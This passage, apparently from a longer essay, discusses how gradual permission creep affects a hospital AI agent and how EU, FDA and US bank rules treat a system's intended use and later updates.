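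For example, nurses on a ward might find that they order a lactate test after almost every alarm, so the hospital lets the system order it. A few months later, the hospital lets the system order antibiotics when the lactate is high. Each step saves time, and neither seems large enough to need a new safety case.

A written statement of use is a partial defence, because each new permission visibly goes beyond it, but it works only if someone has the authority to refuse. Aguirre proposes changing the incentives by law. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even without negligence, while developers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Hospitals can also get some of the benefits of agency without an agent on the ward, by having an agent develop a specialist model that people test and then freeze. But this doesn't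 fully answer Branwen's second argument, since a frozen model can't order the test that would resolve its uncertainty.

### How the rules treat intended use

A safety case begins with a stated use, and regulators in Europe and the United States also rely on stated uses. In late 2026, they were still working out how to apply this approach to general models.

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date applies to credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and the later one to medical devices.

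The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose. A model for assessing people's creditworthiness is generally high-risk whether it is a logistic regression or an LLM, so the Act does not favour narrow models as such. Under Article 25 of the 2024 text, a bank that turns a general chatbot that isn't high-risk into a credit scorer takes on the legal duties of the system's provider. Whoever chooses the high-risk use is therefore responsible for the evidence, even if a vendor controls most of the information about the model.

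In the United States, the FDA has traditionally reviewed a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can now ask the FDA to approve planned model updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The agency issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025.

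Changes made under a predetermined change control plan must normally stay within the device's intended use, according to MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A maker of ward alarms could get advance approval to retrain its model on new patients, but would usually need a new submission before the alarm could recommend treatment. This suits specialist models well but general agents less so, because a vendor's update may change what an agent can do in ways nobody planned. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most makers of AI devices don't use such plans.

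The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency would rate a device's risk on two scales. The first runs from giving information, through recommending an action, to acting without supervision. The second is the harm a wrong output could cause. Even if both had the same accuracy, the fixed ward alarm would rate lower than the agent on the first scale, so the agent would need more evidence. The agency would assess the finished device for its intended use, not the underlying foundation model alone.

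The FDA has also asked for ideas on problems it hasn't solved. One risk in its discussion paper, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA wants to know how manufacturers could detect updates to another company's model, for example through contracts or technical controls. Lenz mainly criticizes the paper for not explaining how a manufacturer should set pass marks for a device whose outputs vary.

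Another question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would supply the many cases from real use that the $3/n$ bound requires. But the patients in the hospital's 30,000 cases would bear the risk, so the trade makes more sense for an agent that suggests a blood test than for one that prescribes a drug. None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only, and its comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice.

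American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), development begins with a clear statement of a model's purpose. The regulators warn that even a sound model can be high-risk if misapplied, and they advise further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. They expect a bank to compare predictions with outcomes, monitor performance as markets change, and apply the same principles to models it buys. A safety case for a model that predicts loan defaults could easily include all of this. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it.

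A footnote in the regulators' model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that predicts default with XGBoost can draw on fifteen years of supervisory experience. If it uses an LLM to estimate the same probability, or has an agent decide the application, it has to work out the appropriate controls under its general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.
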